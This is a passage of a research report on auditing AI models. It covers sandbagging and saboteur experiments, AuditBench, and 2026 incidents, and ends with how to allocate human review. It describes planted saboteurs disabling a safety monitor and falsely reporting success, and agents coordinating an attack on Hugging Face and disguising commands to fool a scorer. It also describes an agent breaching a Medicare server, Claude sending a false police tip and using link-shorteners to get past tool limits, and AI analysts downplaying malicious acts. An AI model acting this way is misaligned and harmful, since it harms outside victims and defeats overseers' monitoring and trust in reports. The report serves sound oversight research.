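This fully restored both models' performance on the tests where they had been sandbagging. Cedar's large gains raised the auditors' credence that it was sandbagging from 25% to 96%. The auditors trained Oak on other tests, saw no improvement in its hacking, and lowered their credence that it was sandbagging. That result was misleading because Oak was sandbagging only on the hacking exercises. The auditors ran out of time to try the method on those exercises, where a later experiment produced a gain of about 35 percentage points.

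Some benign models improved too. Baobab gained 10 points on the science questions, which kept the auditors' credence at 92%. On tic-tac-toe, most models reached nearly 100% after training because the opponent always played the same way and a model could win by repeating the demonstrated moves. The size of a gain was also a poor measure of how much a model had been hiding, since Oak's password raised its hacking score by only 13 points.

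In a commentary on the game, two of the researchers pointed out that a model that scores higher when given a password is not structurally different from a benign model that scores higher when given the right prompt. Taylor and colleagues suggest that the auditors might have done better if the sandbagging models had been trained to think of themselves as underperforming, because the auditors would then have had more to find than a gap in scores.

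Developers can remove sandbagging without resolving this difficulty. They can train every model on correct demonstrations before testing it for dangerous abilities, and any hidden ability should then appear whether or not anyone suspected the model of sandbagging. If the training also improves a model that wasn't sandbagging, that is not a problem, because the developer wants to know the most that each model can do. The AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* argues that detection still matters because sandbagging could be a sign of other deceptive behavior, and notes that outside testers often cannot train the models they test.

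The method needs correct answers to train on, and these may not exist for open-ended work such as research. Training on other tasks is a weak substitute, as Oak showed. Sandbagging may therefore be hardest to remove from the work that is hardest to judge, which somewhat supports the view that these cases are the most dangerous. Taylor and colleagues did not measure this, because they tested only tasks with clear correct answers.

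### Saboteurs that did not hide

Auditors at Anthropic did far better against models that made little effort to hide. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of an internal Claude model to sabotage the company's own work, but not to evade an audit. They then ran a light version of Anthropic's pre-release audit on these three models and two benign ones.

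An automated auditor first ran about 2,100 test conversations with the models and scored each one for signs of misbehavior. Samuel Bowman, who has a similar role in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to judge all five models. He identified all three saboteurs with more than 97% confidence and gave each benign model less than a 50% chance of being a saboteur.

The evidence against the saboteurs was much more direct than a low test score. In one conversation, an engineer asked a model to fix a safety monitor that kept running out of memory and crashing. The model made two of the monitor's detection functions return nothing, which disabled its checks for deception and self-preservation, and then reported the monitor fixed. This would be very harmful in a real system, but anyone who read the changes could see what was wrong.

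An auditor needs only one example to catch overt sabotage. If a model commits it in 1% of relevant conversations, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one case. To detect subtle underperformance, an auditor may have to compare averages across many tasks, which Treutlein and colleagues say their automated auditor does not do effectively.

The automated auditor would have missed two of the three saboteurs without Bowman. It almost always flagged individual conversations correctly, but its overall report left those conversations out, and the models' average scores did not stand out. For example, if an ordinary model averages 3 on a scale of 1 to 10 across 2,000 conversations, a saboteur that scores 10 in 20 of them and 3 in the rest averages 3.07. Bowman found most of the incriminating examples by reading the highest-scoring conversations.

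As in the sandbagging game, the benign models made the task harder by behaving oddly. Both misbehaved more than the Claude models Anthropic had released. One of them wrote a clearly false report while acting as a monitor, but Bowman looked for more examples of clear sabotage and found none. Treutlein and colleagues say the saboteurs' average scores would have been enough to identify all three if the benign models had behaved as well as a released model.

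### The same behavior, trained in differently

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) varied how a flaw got into a model while keeping the flaw the same. The researchers chose 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering users or favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and trained each one into four versions of the same model. Two versions learned the behavior from example conversations and two from invented documents that described it. The researchers then trained all 56 models not to confess, using examples of good concealment, and for half of the models this training also penalized confessions.

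An AI auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. It could make ten guesses about the hidden behavior at the end of each investigation, and it succeeded if any guess was right.

The auditor succeeded 51.3% of the time on models that had learned their behaviors from documents and had not been penalized for confessing, but only 22.2% of the time on models that had learned them from conversations and had been penalized. Both groups had the same 14 behaviors, so the seriousness of the flaws cannot explain the difference.

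Which tools worked best also depended on how the model was trained. Using ordinary chat alone, the auditor succeeded in 35.5% of all investigations. With a tool that had the model continue many pieces of plain text, outside the usual chat format, the auditor succeeded in 58% of all investigations and 86.6% of those on the easiest group. On the hardest group, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points, and nine of the twelve did worse. A developer who had tested a tool only on easy models would overestimate how well it works on hard ones.

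Some tools made the auditor suspect the wrong things. One altered a model's activations to make it more honest, but the altered models often admitted to faults they didn't have. The auditor followed these false leads, and its success rate fell to 22.3%. Another tool supplied summaries of conversations from a separate automated audit. The auditor then found deference to mistaken users in 41 of 64 investigations, up from 17 without the summaries, but it found a hidden concern for animal welfare in only 37, down from 60. It had spent much of its effort on suspicions raised by the summaries, such as self-preservation, and explored less on its own.

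The auditor easily found behaviors that appear in nearly every reply, such as flattery, but often missed those that appear only in certain situations. Sheshadri and colleagues give three examples of the latter: the preference for Russia's interests, hiding messages in data that the model believes is artificial, and giving Anthropic researchers only praise. The first two sound more serious than flattery, but the third doesn't. Whether the auditor finds a behavior seems to depend more on how often it appears than on how much harm it could do, although Sheshadri and colleagues did not rate the behaviors for harm.

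Every model in AuditBench has a planted behavior, so the benchmark cannot show whether the auditor would recognize a model without one. Its scoring is also lenient, since an audit could count as a success even if nine of the ten guesses were wrong. An earlier experiment, *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, also included no benign models. Three of its four teams discovered what was wrong with a model, but they did not have to decide whether a model was flawed, as the auditors in the sandbagging game did.

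### Auditing research code

Auditors may also need to judge whether an AI system has sabotaged a piece of research. A 2026 benchmark tested this with nine machine-learning projects. Each auditor received a paper and its code, with a 50% chance that someone had altered the code to change the main finding. The auditor then estimated the probability that the project had been sabotaged.

The best AI auditor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had an AUROC of 0.77. People with two hours and AI help reached 0.68. Most auditors were too suspicious, with most of their credences above 50%, because honest research code also contains bugs and questionable choices. Claude Opus 4.6 was too trusting. Most of its credences were below 50%, even when it had proposed a correct fix, so it sometimes found the problem but considered it a reasonable decision.

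The human auditors also differed in how suspicious they were overall, which lowered their combined score. Suppose one auditor gives an honest project a 70% chance of sabotage and a sabotaged one 90%, while another gives an honest project 10% and a sabotaged one 30%. Each auditor ranks their own two projects correctly. But when the four credences are pooled, the honest project at 70% ranks above the sabotaged one at 30%, and the AUROC falls from 1.0 to 0.75. A team that uses suspicion to choose what to review should therefore compare each credence with others from the same auditor.

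### How far these results carry over

All these experiments used planted flaws, which could be easier or harder to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that planting a flaw through narrow training leaves traces inside the model that make it easier to audit. Taylor and colleagues note that their sandbagging models could be harder to catch than real ones. Their models had learned directly when to underperform, so they didn't have to reason about it. A real sandbagging model might have to work out when to hold back, and auditors could catch it by reading its reasoning.

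Planting a behavior in a model can also partly fail. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes a check of 13 of the smaller models released with AuditBench. Only seven showed their planted behavior on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it and far more often than an unmodified model did. When an auditor fails to find a behavior, the reason may therefore be that the model seldom shows it. The main AuditBench results come from larger models, all of which showed their planted behavior more than the original model did.

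Every study except AuditBench used a small number of models. An audit that catches only 37% of overt saboteurs would still catch three out of three about 5% of the time. Taylor and colleagues had ten models across both games and one team of auditors in each, and they say these numbers are too small to estimate a detection rate.

The builders also decided how hard the cases would be. In the sandbagging game, they chose models and tests that they expected to defeat the auditors, so the result of one correct verdict in five can't be used to estimate how auditors would do with ordinary models. The overt saboteurs were meant to be a basic test. Together, the two games suggest that auditors can be right when a model does something blatant, and badly wrong when a model's only fault is a low score. The games don't establish how common either kind of model would be.

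Flawed cases were also far more common than they are likely to be in practice. They made up two of the five models in the sandbagging game, three of the five in Anthropic's game and about half of the research projects. If sabotage were as rare as deception was in the earlier example of the low-belief detector, most of the projects an auditor flagged would be honest.

There is less evidence about real audits, where nobody knows the right answer in advance. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. Its main disagreement was about how well Anthropic's alignment assessment could detect misbehavior, partly because the model might have recognized that it was being tested. METR also knew of some minor misbehavior that the assessment had missed, and suspected there was more of the same kind.

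## Whether the serious incidents of 2026 were hard to recognize

Nobody planted the misbehavior in the serious incidents of 2026, so they show how problems come to light when no one knows the answer in advance. Each incident has a *detection delay*, from the act until someone recognizes the problem, and a *disclosure delay*, from then until the people affected hear about it. Only the detection delay could reflect how hard a case was to recognize, because the disclosure delay starts after someone has recognized it. But a long detection delay may just mean that nobody looked, so it also matters whether a reviewer shown the record would have recognized the problem.

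### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software. Each agent had to exploit a weakness in a program and retrieve a hidden piece of data. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from the internet and from one another, and it turned off some of its usual safeguards to see what the models could do.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged messages through a shared service for installing software. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, apparently to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. OpenAI reports that the agents ran their own code on Hugging Face's live systems and downloaded four private code repositories.

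Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first and announced it on July 16. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its data was affected. On July 19, an alert led OpenAI to agents misbehaving inside its own network. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, describes how OpenAI connected the agents to the intrusion a day later, when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face already had. OpenAI announced its role on July 21.

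OpenAI therefore took nine days to recognize a break-in that began on July 11, but its staff had seen warning signs well before that:

- Around May 26, an internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board, and saw agents reaching the internet without permission.
- On June 27, a security tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the software service as a message board and as a route through the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop.
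- On July 5, after the agents' activity had made the service crash, responders found that someone had taken administrator-level control of it. They took it offline and revoked the agents' credentials. Cybersecurity tests resumed on July 7.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI "missed and failed to act on" several of these signs. The June responders saw what the agents were doing but misjudged where it could lead. OpenAI adds that the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand at the time how significant the agents' messages were.

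A reviewer who read the transcripts would probably have recognized the problem. Agents wrote openly about cheating, and METR found that they joined the attack on Hugging Face despite recognizing that it was outside their assigned tasks. In the comments on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, an online version of METR's report, one reader argued that a knowledgeable person could see cheating, coordination and hacking in any one transcript. Another agreed that most transcripts contained obvious evidence of cheating and coordination, but doubted that a randomly chosen one would have shown the attack as clearly.

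The transcripts were not entirely reliable, because agents had disguised some commands as others in about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated. The agents were trying to fool the automatic scorer, and they described these attempts explicitly in their reasoning. OpenAI found little evidence that they tried to mislead human reviewers.

The amount of material was a greater obstacle. METR's three investigators (two of its staff and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research) had about 1,300 very long transcripts and six days at OpenAI's offices. They left much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. In one episode, which a commenter quoted from METR's report, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code under an innocuous description. The AI analyst that wrote up the episode did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive.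 A second AI analyst suggested that the first might have exaggerated the problem, because other agents had approved the change. METR had no specific evidence that either analyst played it down on purpose, but a person who relied on their summaries could have misjudged an episode that was plain in the transcript.

The incident also fits the earlier finding that agents often cheat more on harder tasks. None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from those 198. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one. The unsolved tasks were extremely hard or impossible for the agents, but the resulting cheating was easy to recognize.

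### The Medicare portal

On June 19, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline based on emails and messages released in the Australian parliament. The agent had first tried and failed to get non-public data from another government body. It then ran commands on the Medicare server without a password and retrieved both public and non-public data.

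OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by August 12, after searching billions of past training and evaluation runs. On September 10, it emailed an address for public security tips at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. Agency staff saw the email the following afternoon and confirmed the weakness on September 15. News of the breach took nine days to reach the prime minister's office.

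Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public in late September. He said that "no personal information is believed to have been accessed at this stage" (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026) and complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to reveal the breach (Kobie, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*, 2026). *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) reported that three other government systems might also have been compromised.

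The record of the breach was probably easy to judge, because an agent researching medical spending has no good reason to run commands on a government server. But the breach was one run among billions, and OpenAI did not know about it for up to eight weeks.

### Actions on real websites

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on October 9, 2026, describes four kinds of misbehavior by Claude models on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. Claude exploited a basic flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, worked around restrictions on data that required a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to get around a web-fetching tool's limits. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than the security incidents it reported earlier.

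Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to the Philadelphia police, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). The model was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On July 18, it reached a page about the killing and wrote to the police that it had seen "someone matching the description" nearby, although the page contained no description. The police system marked the tip as spam, and nobody investigated it.

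The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". According to the Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026), two months passed before Anthropic reported it. Neither account separates how long Anthropic took to find the tip from how long it then took to tell the police.

Anyone who read the message alongside the web page would have known it was false. But a reviewer who only checked whether Claude had followed its instructions might have passed it, because the instructions banned logging in, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but not filling in forms. The shortened links may have been harder to spot, because they look like ordinary web use unless the reviewer knows what the tool was supposed to block.

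### Attacks on targets that seemed simulated

Other incidents were harder to recognize from the agent's actions alone. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems during hacking tests. Claude had been told it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the internet.

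A reviewer who also believed the network was simulated would have seen an agent doing its assigned exercise. The reviewer needed to know that the network was real, much as an evaluator of *ImpossibleBench* transcripts needs to know that someone altered the tests. These cases were also less clearly misbehavior rather than honest error, at least until Claude had good reason to think its targets were real.

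In another case, the UK AI Security Institute deliberately allowed internet access while testing Claude Mythos 5 on a hacking exercise. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, and its actions affected real people and organizations. The institute published its own report on August 4.

### How long detection and disclosure took

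The table compares the incidents whose dates are clearest. The last column is a judgment based on the published accounts.

| Incident | Who recognized it first | Detection delay | Disclosure delay | Plain from the record? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, July 11–13 | Hugging Face | At most 5 days for Hugging Face, 9 for OpenAI | OpenAI told Hugging Face the same day and the public a day later | Yes, in most transcripts |
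| Medicare, June 19 | OpenAI | Up to 54 days | At least 29 days to the agency, then about 2 weeks to the public | Probably |
| False police tip, July 18 | Anthropic | Unknown | Unknown, but about 2 months including detection | Yes |
| Claude intrusion, January | Anthropic | 6 to 8 months | Less than 6 weeks to the public | Only if the reviewer knew the network was real |

Much of the public criticism over the Medicare breach concerned disclosure, which has no bearing on whether the breach was hard to recognize. The January intrusion took the longest to detect and was also the hardest of the four to judge from the record. But detection took months because Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed a set from tests with internet access, not because a reviewer was puzzled. Anthropic came across that set in August while gathering material to share with METR.

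### What OpenAI's monitoring covered

Before these incidents, OpenAI was already using an AI model to monitor its internal coding agents. In March 2026, it described the first five months of this monitoring. IT Brief Australia reports that the system had covered tens of millions of records of the agents' work. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate alerts, many of them because OpenAI's own staff were deliberately testing the system. No real conversation triggered the highest alert level. The monitor flagged every case that employees had reported separately, and some they had not.

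If the total was 20 million, there was one moderate alert for every 20,000 records. OpenAI said that the monitor saw more than 99.9% of its internal coding traffic, and that most of the rest came from unusual or local setups. That figure covers only coding, so it does not rule out serious misbehavior in other kinds of work. In its later report on the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI said that its monitoring had focused on internal coding rather than on research workloads. The attack came from agents in an evaluation, and OpenAI found the Medicare breach by searching training and evaluation runs.

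The highest level was also meant for rare forms of misalignment such as coherent scheming. Agents that break into a company to pass a test might not qualify, however much harm they do. A count of zero at that level therefore doesn't rule out serious incidents.

The match with employees' reports is encouraging but limited evidence. Suppose employees had reported 30 cases. A monitor that misses 10% of such cases would have only about a 4% chance of catching all 30, so catching them all would be good evidence that the actual monitor misses fewer than 10%. But that evidence would cover only the kinds of cases employees notice, not any that both they and the monitor tend to miss.

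### Lack of review or hard judgment

Most of these incidents look easy to recognize once someone with the right information examines them. The Medicare breach and the false tip were more likely missed for lack of review than because they were hard to judge. A reviewer reading such transcripts might still have missed one, since people often overlook rare problems, but that would not mean the case was hard to understand.

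The Hugging Face incident fits this explanation less well. People at OpenAI reviewed the agents' activity on June 27 and allowed the run to continue. They had recognized the misbehavior but underestimated its possible consequences. OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

OpenAI also says that its current monitor, which reads agents' reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, given how openly the agents wrote, but OpenAI was judging the monitor against an attack it already understood. An alert helps only if people act on it, and the June alert did not lead them to stop the run. OpenAI now expects teams that receive one of the most severe alerts to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

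The incidents that were hardest to judge were not clearly the most harmful. The attack on Hugging Face was probably the most serious, but it was also conspicuous, since it involved more than 70,000 messages and files and its precursors had crashed a service and set off alarms. This supports the earlier argument that elaborate schemes leave more traces. A single agent carried out the Medicare breach, which went unnoticed for much longer. Link-shortening, which a reviewer might easily have approved, did little harm.

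The incidents give some support to the view that misbehavior concentrates where review is weak. OpenAI ran highly capable agents in research settings without the safeguards it uses for customers, and monitored their reasoning less there than in coding work. But OpenAI had placed the agents in these weakly monitored settings, so they did not need to seek them out. The incidents therefore do not show that agents shift their misbehavior to other settings when the focus of review changes.

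### Incidents that nobody recognized

These conclusions rest on a list of incidents that somebody recognized, and nobody can tell from the list how many subtle incidents are missing. Suppose there were 20 plain incidents and 20 subtle ones, and companies eventually recognized 90% of the plain ones but only 10% of the subtle ones. The list would contain 18 plain incidents and 2 subtle ones, with 18 subtle ones missing. It would look almost the same if there were only 2 subtle incidents and companies recognized 90% of both kinds.

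The missing incidents may also differ in kind from the recorded ones. Hugging Face had its own security staff, who could notice an intrusion even if OpenAI did not. When an AI system does flawed safety research or hides an ability during a test, there is no outside victim to raise the alarm. People who think the hardest cases are the most dangerous worry most about cases like these. Because such cases are easy to miss, their absence from the 2026 record is weak evidence that they are rare or harmless. Outside victims can't be relied on to raise the alarm either. Services Australia learned of its breach from OpenAI's email, and the Philadelphia police had the false tip in their system for two months without knowing where it came from.

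Companies also choose which incidents to publish. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies and that it wants companies to log them systematically. Systematic logging would reduce the bias from selective publication, but it would still miss incidents nobody had recognized.

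### What retrospective searches have added

Companies can find some of the missing incidents by searching old records with better tools. OpenAI found the Medicare breach this way. It also reviewed millions of records from training and evaluation, and found that in the runs that contributed to the Hugging Face attack, agents cheated more as training went on. In one of those runs, unauthorized messages between agents were about as common at the end as at the beginning, but more serious ones, such as those sharing data the agents were not supposed to share, became much more common.

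After finding the January intrusion, Anthropic widened its search from about 141,000 transcripts to about 481 million. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, selected 9.2 million transcripts (about 2%), which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four known intrusions again and no others of similar or greater severity.

This is better evidence than the original list because it covers many records that people had never examined. It makes it less likely that Anthropic missed many other intrusions like the four it knew about. But four cases are a small test, since a search that caught only half of such cases would still find all four about 6% of the time. Claude also could not review transcripts that the first scan did not select.

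A search can miss serious misbehavior of a kind it wasn't designed to find. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on August 31, describes using automated monitors to check recent internal evaluations for models that had escaped their test environments, or for mistakes in how the company had set up those environments. The company found several such mistakes that models had used, but none that had led them to compromise outside systems. Haiku had sent the false police tip six weeks earlier, and it hadn't needed to escape its test environment to do so because its task already allowed it to use real websites.

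Retrospective searches have so far mostly found more incidents that were easy to recognize once found. That is some evidence that unexamined records contain many easy cases, but a search that relies on an AI reviewer will tend to find the cases the reviewer can recognize. If Claude had read a transcript of subtle sabotage and judged it harmless, Anthropic's search would have counted it among the millions with nothing serious. Finding such a case would require another method, such as tracing a later failure back to it or more closely reading records the search had cleared, perhaps chosen at random.

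## How to divide a limited amount of review

Reading records closely takes time, so a team has to choose which ones to review. It could choose the cases its evaluators are unsure about, the cases with the most at stake, a random sample, or a mix of these.

### The value of one more review

A review prevents harm only if the case contains misbehavior, the misbehavior would do damage, and the reviewer catches it. The expected value of one more review is therefore

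value = *p* × *h* × *c*,

where *p* is the chance that the case contains misbehavior, *h* is the harm if nobody catches it, and *c* is the chance that the reviewer does. Difficulty can raise *p*, if agents misbehave more often in cases that are hard to judge. But it also tends to lower *c*, because reviewers miss more in those cases.

Suppose a team can review 500 of the 10,000 outputs in patterns A and B, described at the start of the report. Assume also that every harmful output does equal harm, and that reviewers who read a harmful output catch it 30% of the time if it is among the 1,000 cases evaluators were unsure about and 90% of the time if it is among the other 9,000.

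| Pattern | Cases reviewed | Harmful outputs among the 500 | Catch rate | Harmful outputs caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Unsure | 8 | 0.3 | 2.4 |
| A | Sure | 0.22 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| B | Unsure | 2 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| B | Sure | 0.89 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

In pattern A, the team does twelve times better by reviewing the unsure cases. In pattern B, harmful outputs are 2.25 times as common among the unsure cases, but the team does slightly better by reviewing the sure ones because reviewers are three times as likely to catch harm there. If harm is equally bad in both groups, reviewing an unsure case next is better only if it is more than three times as likely to be harmful as a sure one. If harm in the unsure cases is twice as bad, that threshold falls to 1.5 times.

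The low catch rate also limits what extra hours of review can achieve, so better tools would help more than more hours. In pattern A, a team that read all 1,000 unsure cases would still miss about 11 of the 16 harmful outputs. A second reading would help only if reviewers had missed them by chance, rather than because evidence was missing. A tool that doubled the catch rate to 0.6 would let the team catch as many harmful outputs in 500 reviews as it now would in 1,000, and twice as many if it read all 1,000. In the sure cases, where the catch rate is already 0.9, even a perfect tool would increase the number caught by only a ninth.

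### What a review costs

Some reviews take much longer than others, so a team should divide the value of each review by the time it takes, which gives *p* × *h* × *c* / *t*. Tax audits provide real figures for this calculation, because audit revenue reflects how likely the taxpayer is to owe more, how much more they owe, and how much of that the auditor finds.

Boning, Hendren and colleagues (2025) estimated in *A Welfare Analysis of Tax Audits Across the Income Distribution* that an extra $1 spent auditing Americans in the top tenth of incomes yields more than $12, compared with $5 for those in the bottom half. A 2023 draft by Boning and colleagues gives the average cost and initial revenue of audits for two groups.

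| Income group | Time per audit | Cost per audit | Initial revenue per $1 spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom half | 28 hours | $5,218 | $0.96 |
| Top 0.1% | 65 hours | $15,170 | $6.29 |

An audit of someone in the top 0.1% cost about three times as much but raised about 19 times as much, roughly $95,000 compared with $5,000. The extra time was worth it because much more money was at stake, even though Guyton and colleagues found that auditors miss much of what the richest people hide. The IRS had chosen most of these people for audit, so the figures don't show what it would collect from high earners picked at random.

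Most of the total return from tax audits came in later years. Using random audits, Boning and colleagues estimated that audited people later paid extra tax worth 3.2 times the initial revenue. Reviewing an AI agent can also help beyond the case reviewed, if developers find the cause of the misbehavior and fix it. But the comparison is loose, because training a model not to do what reviewers catch may leave the misbehavior they miss.

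A team can also choose how long to spend on each case. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research argues in *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* that, given enough time, people could understand almost any single action by the first very powerful AI systems, but they wouldn't have enough time to do this for every action. He suggests that if larger models learn more from each example, the best way to train them might use far fewer labels (judgments of how good an action was) and put much more effort into each.

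Suppose a team has 100 hours, enough for 1,000 six-minute reviews or 100 one-hour reviews. The long reviews catch more misbehavior only if their catch rate is more than ten times as high. If a quick look catches 5% and an hour catches 60%, the long reviews catch more. If a quick look catches 20%, even perfect long reviews would catch only half as much. Long reviews make sense mainly where a quick look catches almost nothing. The balance may differ for training, where a wrong label can reinforce the wrong behavior.

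Shlegeris also distinguishes between reviewing too few cases and finishing reviews too late. If a reviewer must approve an action before an agent takes it, a long review delays the agent.

### Reviewing what evaluators doubt

There is good evidence that reviewing doubtful cases can find ordinary errors efficiently. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), an AI rater checked the accuracy of 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models. The rater judged each sentence 50 times, and the level of agreement among those verdicts was used as its confidence. Human verdicts then replaced the rater's on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 0.62 or lower.

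| Who judged | Accuracy on the 280 doubtful sentences | Accuracy on all 1,918 |
|---|---|---|
| AI rater | 60.5% | 87.7% |
| People, by majority vote | 71.3% | 80.6% |
| People on the 280, AI rater on the rest | 71.3% | 89.3% |

These figures imply that the 280 doubtful sentences, 15% of the total, contained about 47% of the AI rater's errors. Even perfect review of those sentences would have left more than half of the errors uncorrected. Jain and colleagues also chose the confidence cutoff from those that worked best on the same data, so the gain might be slightly smaller on new sentences.

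When reviewers could see search results and relevant quotations, the combined accuracy of the reviewers and the AI rater rose to 91.3%. That was 3.6 percentage points above the AI rater alone, compared with a gain of 1.6 points from unaided reviewers. Also showing reviewers the AI's verdict and confidence made them rely on the AI too much. The benefit may not last, because even the search results and quotations stopped helping as reviewers gained practice.

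*Beat the Machine*, by Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, calls the errors a model makes with high confidence *unknown unknowns* and those it makes with low confidence *known unknowns*. A team that reviews only low-confidence cases will miss all the unknown unknowns.

Attenberg and colleagues paid people to find web pages that fooled two classifiers, one for adult content and one for hate speech. The payment for each error rose with the classifier's confidence, up to 50 cents. They compared this with a standard check, a random sample spread evenly across confidence levels.

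| Classifier | Errors in the standard sample | Errors among pages people submitted |
|---|---|---|
| Adult content | 16% | More than 25% |
| Hate speech | 9% | 27% |

In a quarter of the errors that people found, the classifier had been 100% confident that an offensive page was harmless. Most errors in the standard sample were near misses. People went looking for confident errors, so the submitted pages can't show how common those errors are in ordinary use. They do show that such errors existed and that the usual check mostly missed them.

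Confident errors can also share a pattern, which makes them easier to find. In *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World*, Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2016) trained an image classifier on black dogs and on cats of other colors. It learned to rely on color, so it confidently called white dogs cats. The researchers grouped the confident verdicts by image features and the classifier's confidence. Their program checked one image from each group, then returned more often to groups where it had found errors, while still occasionally trying the others. When it could check a fifth of the images, this worked better than checking at random or checking the least confident verdicts.

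That comparison put reviewing doubtful cases at some disadvantage, because Lakkaraju and colleagues had already excluded low-confidence verdicts. Their method also works only if errors cluster by features available to the program and the reviewer recognizes an error when shown one. If an AI system varied its misbehavior to avoid a pattern, the misbehavior would be harder to find this way.

People can also miss errors and still be confident in the work. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an AI agent. In some tasks the agent's code passed the available tests but contained a hidden defect. Participants missed the defect in 43 of 71 such tasks, and in 34 of those 43 they rated their confidence that the code met the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5.

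Participants rated how thoroughly they had checked the code at 4.14 on average when they caught the defect and 3.49 when they missed it, while their confidence hardly differed. They also spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, though the longer time presumably includes fixing the code. A team could therefore give a second review to cases that a reviewer said they checked less thoroughly than usual, even if the reviewer felt sure.

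### Reviewing what is high-stakes

Ranking cases by stakes uses *h* in the formula and doesn't depend on anyone feeling doubt. It requires a way to estimate the stakes of millions of cases with little compute. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) used probes like those in the sandbagging game to estimate whether a conversation could lead to significant harm, as when a user asks for medical advice. The probes read the activations of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

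The researchers trained the probes on invented examples and tested them on six other datasets, most of them real conversations or documents. The probes' average AUROC was above 0.91, similar to that of medium-sized language models prompted or trained for the task. They needed about a millionth of the computation because they reused activations that the Llama model had already produced.

The probes still missed many high-stakes conversations. With a cutoff that wrongly flagged 1% of low-stakes conversations, the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes ones, and the best language model caught 55%. If 100 of 10,000 conversations were high-stakes, the probe would catch 43 of them, miss 57, and wrongly flag 99 others. McKenzie and colleagues therefore suggest using probes as a first filter, then having a model that uses more compute judge the cases where the probe's output is least certain.

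The tests were also easier than real use in one respect, because the researchers left out conversations whose stakes were ambiguous. GPT-4o labeled the conversations, so the probes may have learned to reproduce its labels of high stakes, although people mostly agreed with them. Particular words could skew a probe's score. A question about collecting a food delivery through an "emergency exit" scored as high-stakes, and a request for a Barcelona itinerary that ended by asking how to harass people scored too low.

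Google has since deployed probes for a narrower purpose. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained them to detect users seeking help with cyberattacks. Sending a larger model the 8% of cases where the probe was least certain gave a lower error rate than using either alone, although the margin of error was wide. Probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones until the researchers changed the probes' design, and the improved probes still did not stop attackers who adapted to them.

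Stakes are only one term in the formula. A conversation about chemotherapy is high-stakes even if the AI answers perfectly, so a team that ranked cases by stakes alone would spend much of its time reviewing good work. Other probes try to detect the misbehavior itself. In *Telling FIBS* (2026), probes for sabotage and deception beat every text monitor that saw only an agent's actions, and cost far less to run. But such a probe can be only as accurate as the model's own beliefs, and false alarms may be a problem in practice. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) adds that a good detector doesn't automatically make a good alarm, and cites work in which acting on a critic's warnings could make results worse even though the critic had an AUROC of 0.94.

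A filter for high-stakes cases may also miss harm that starts in a seemingly unimportant one. The assignments that led to the false murder tip and the Medicare breach gave little warning, so a filter would have had to screen the agents' actions.

### Reviewing at random

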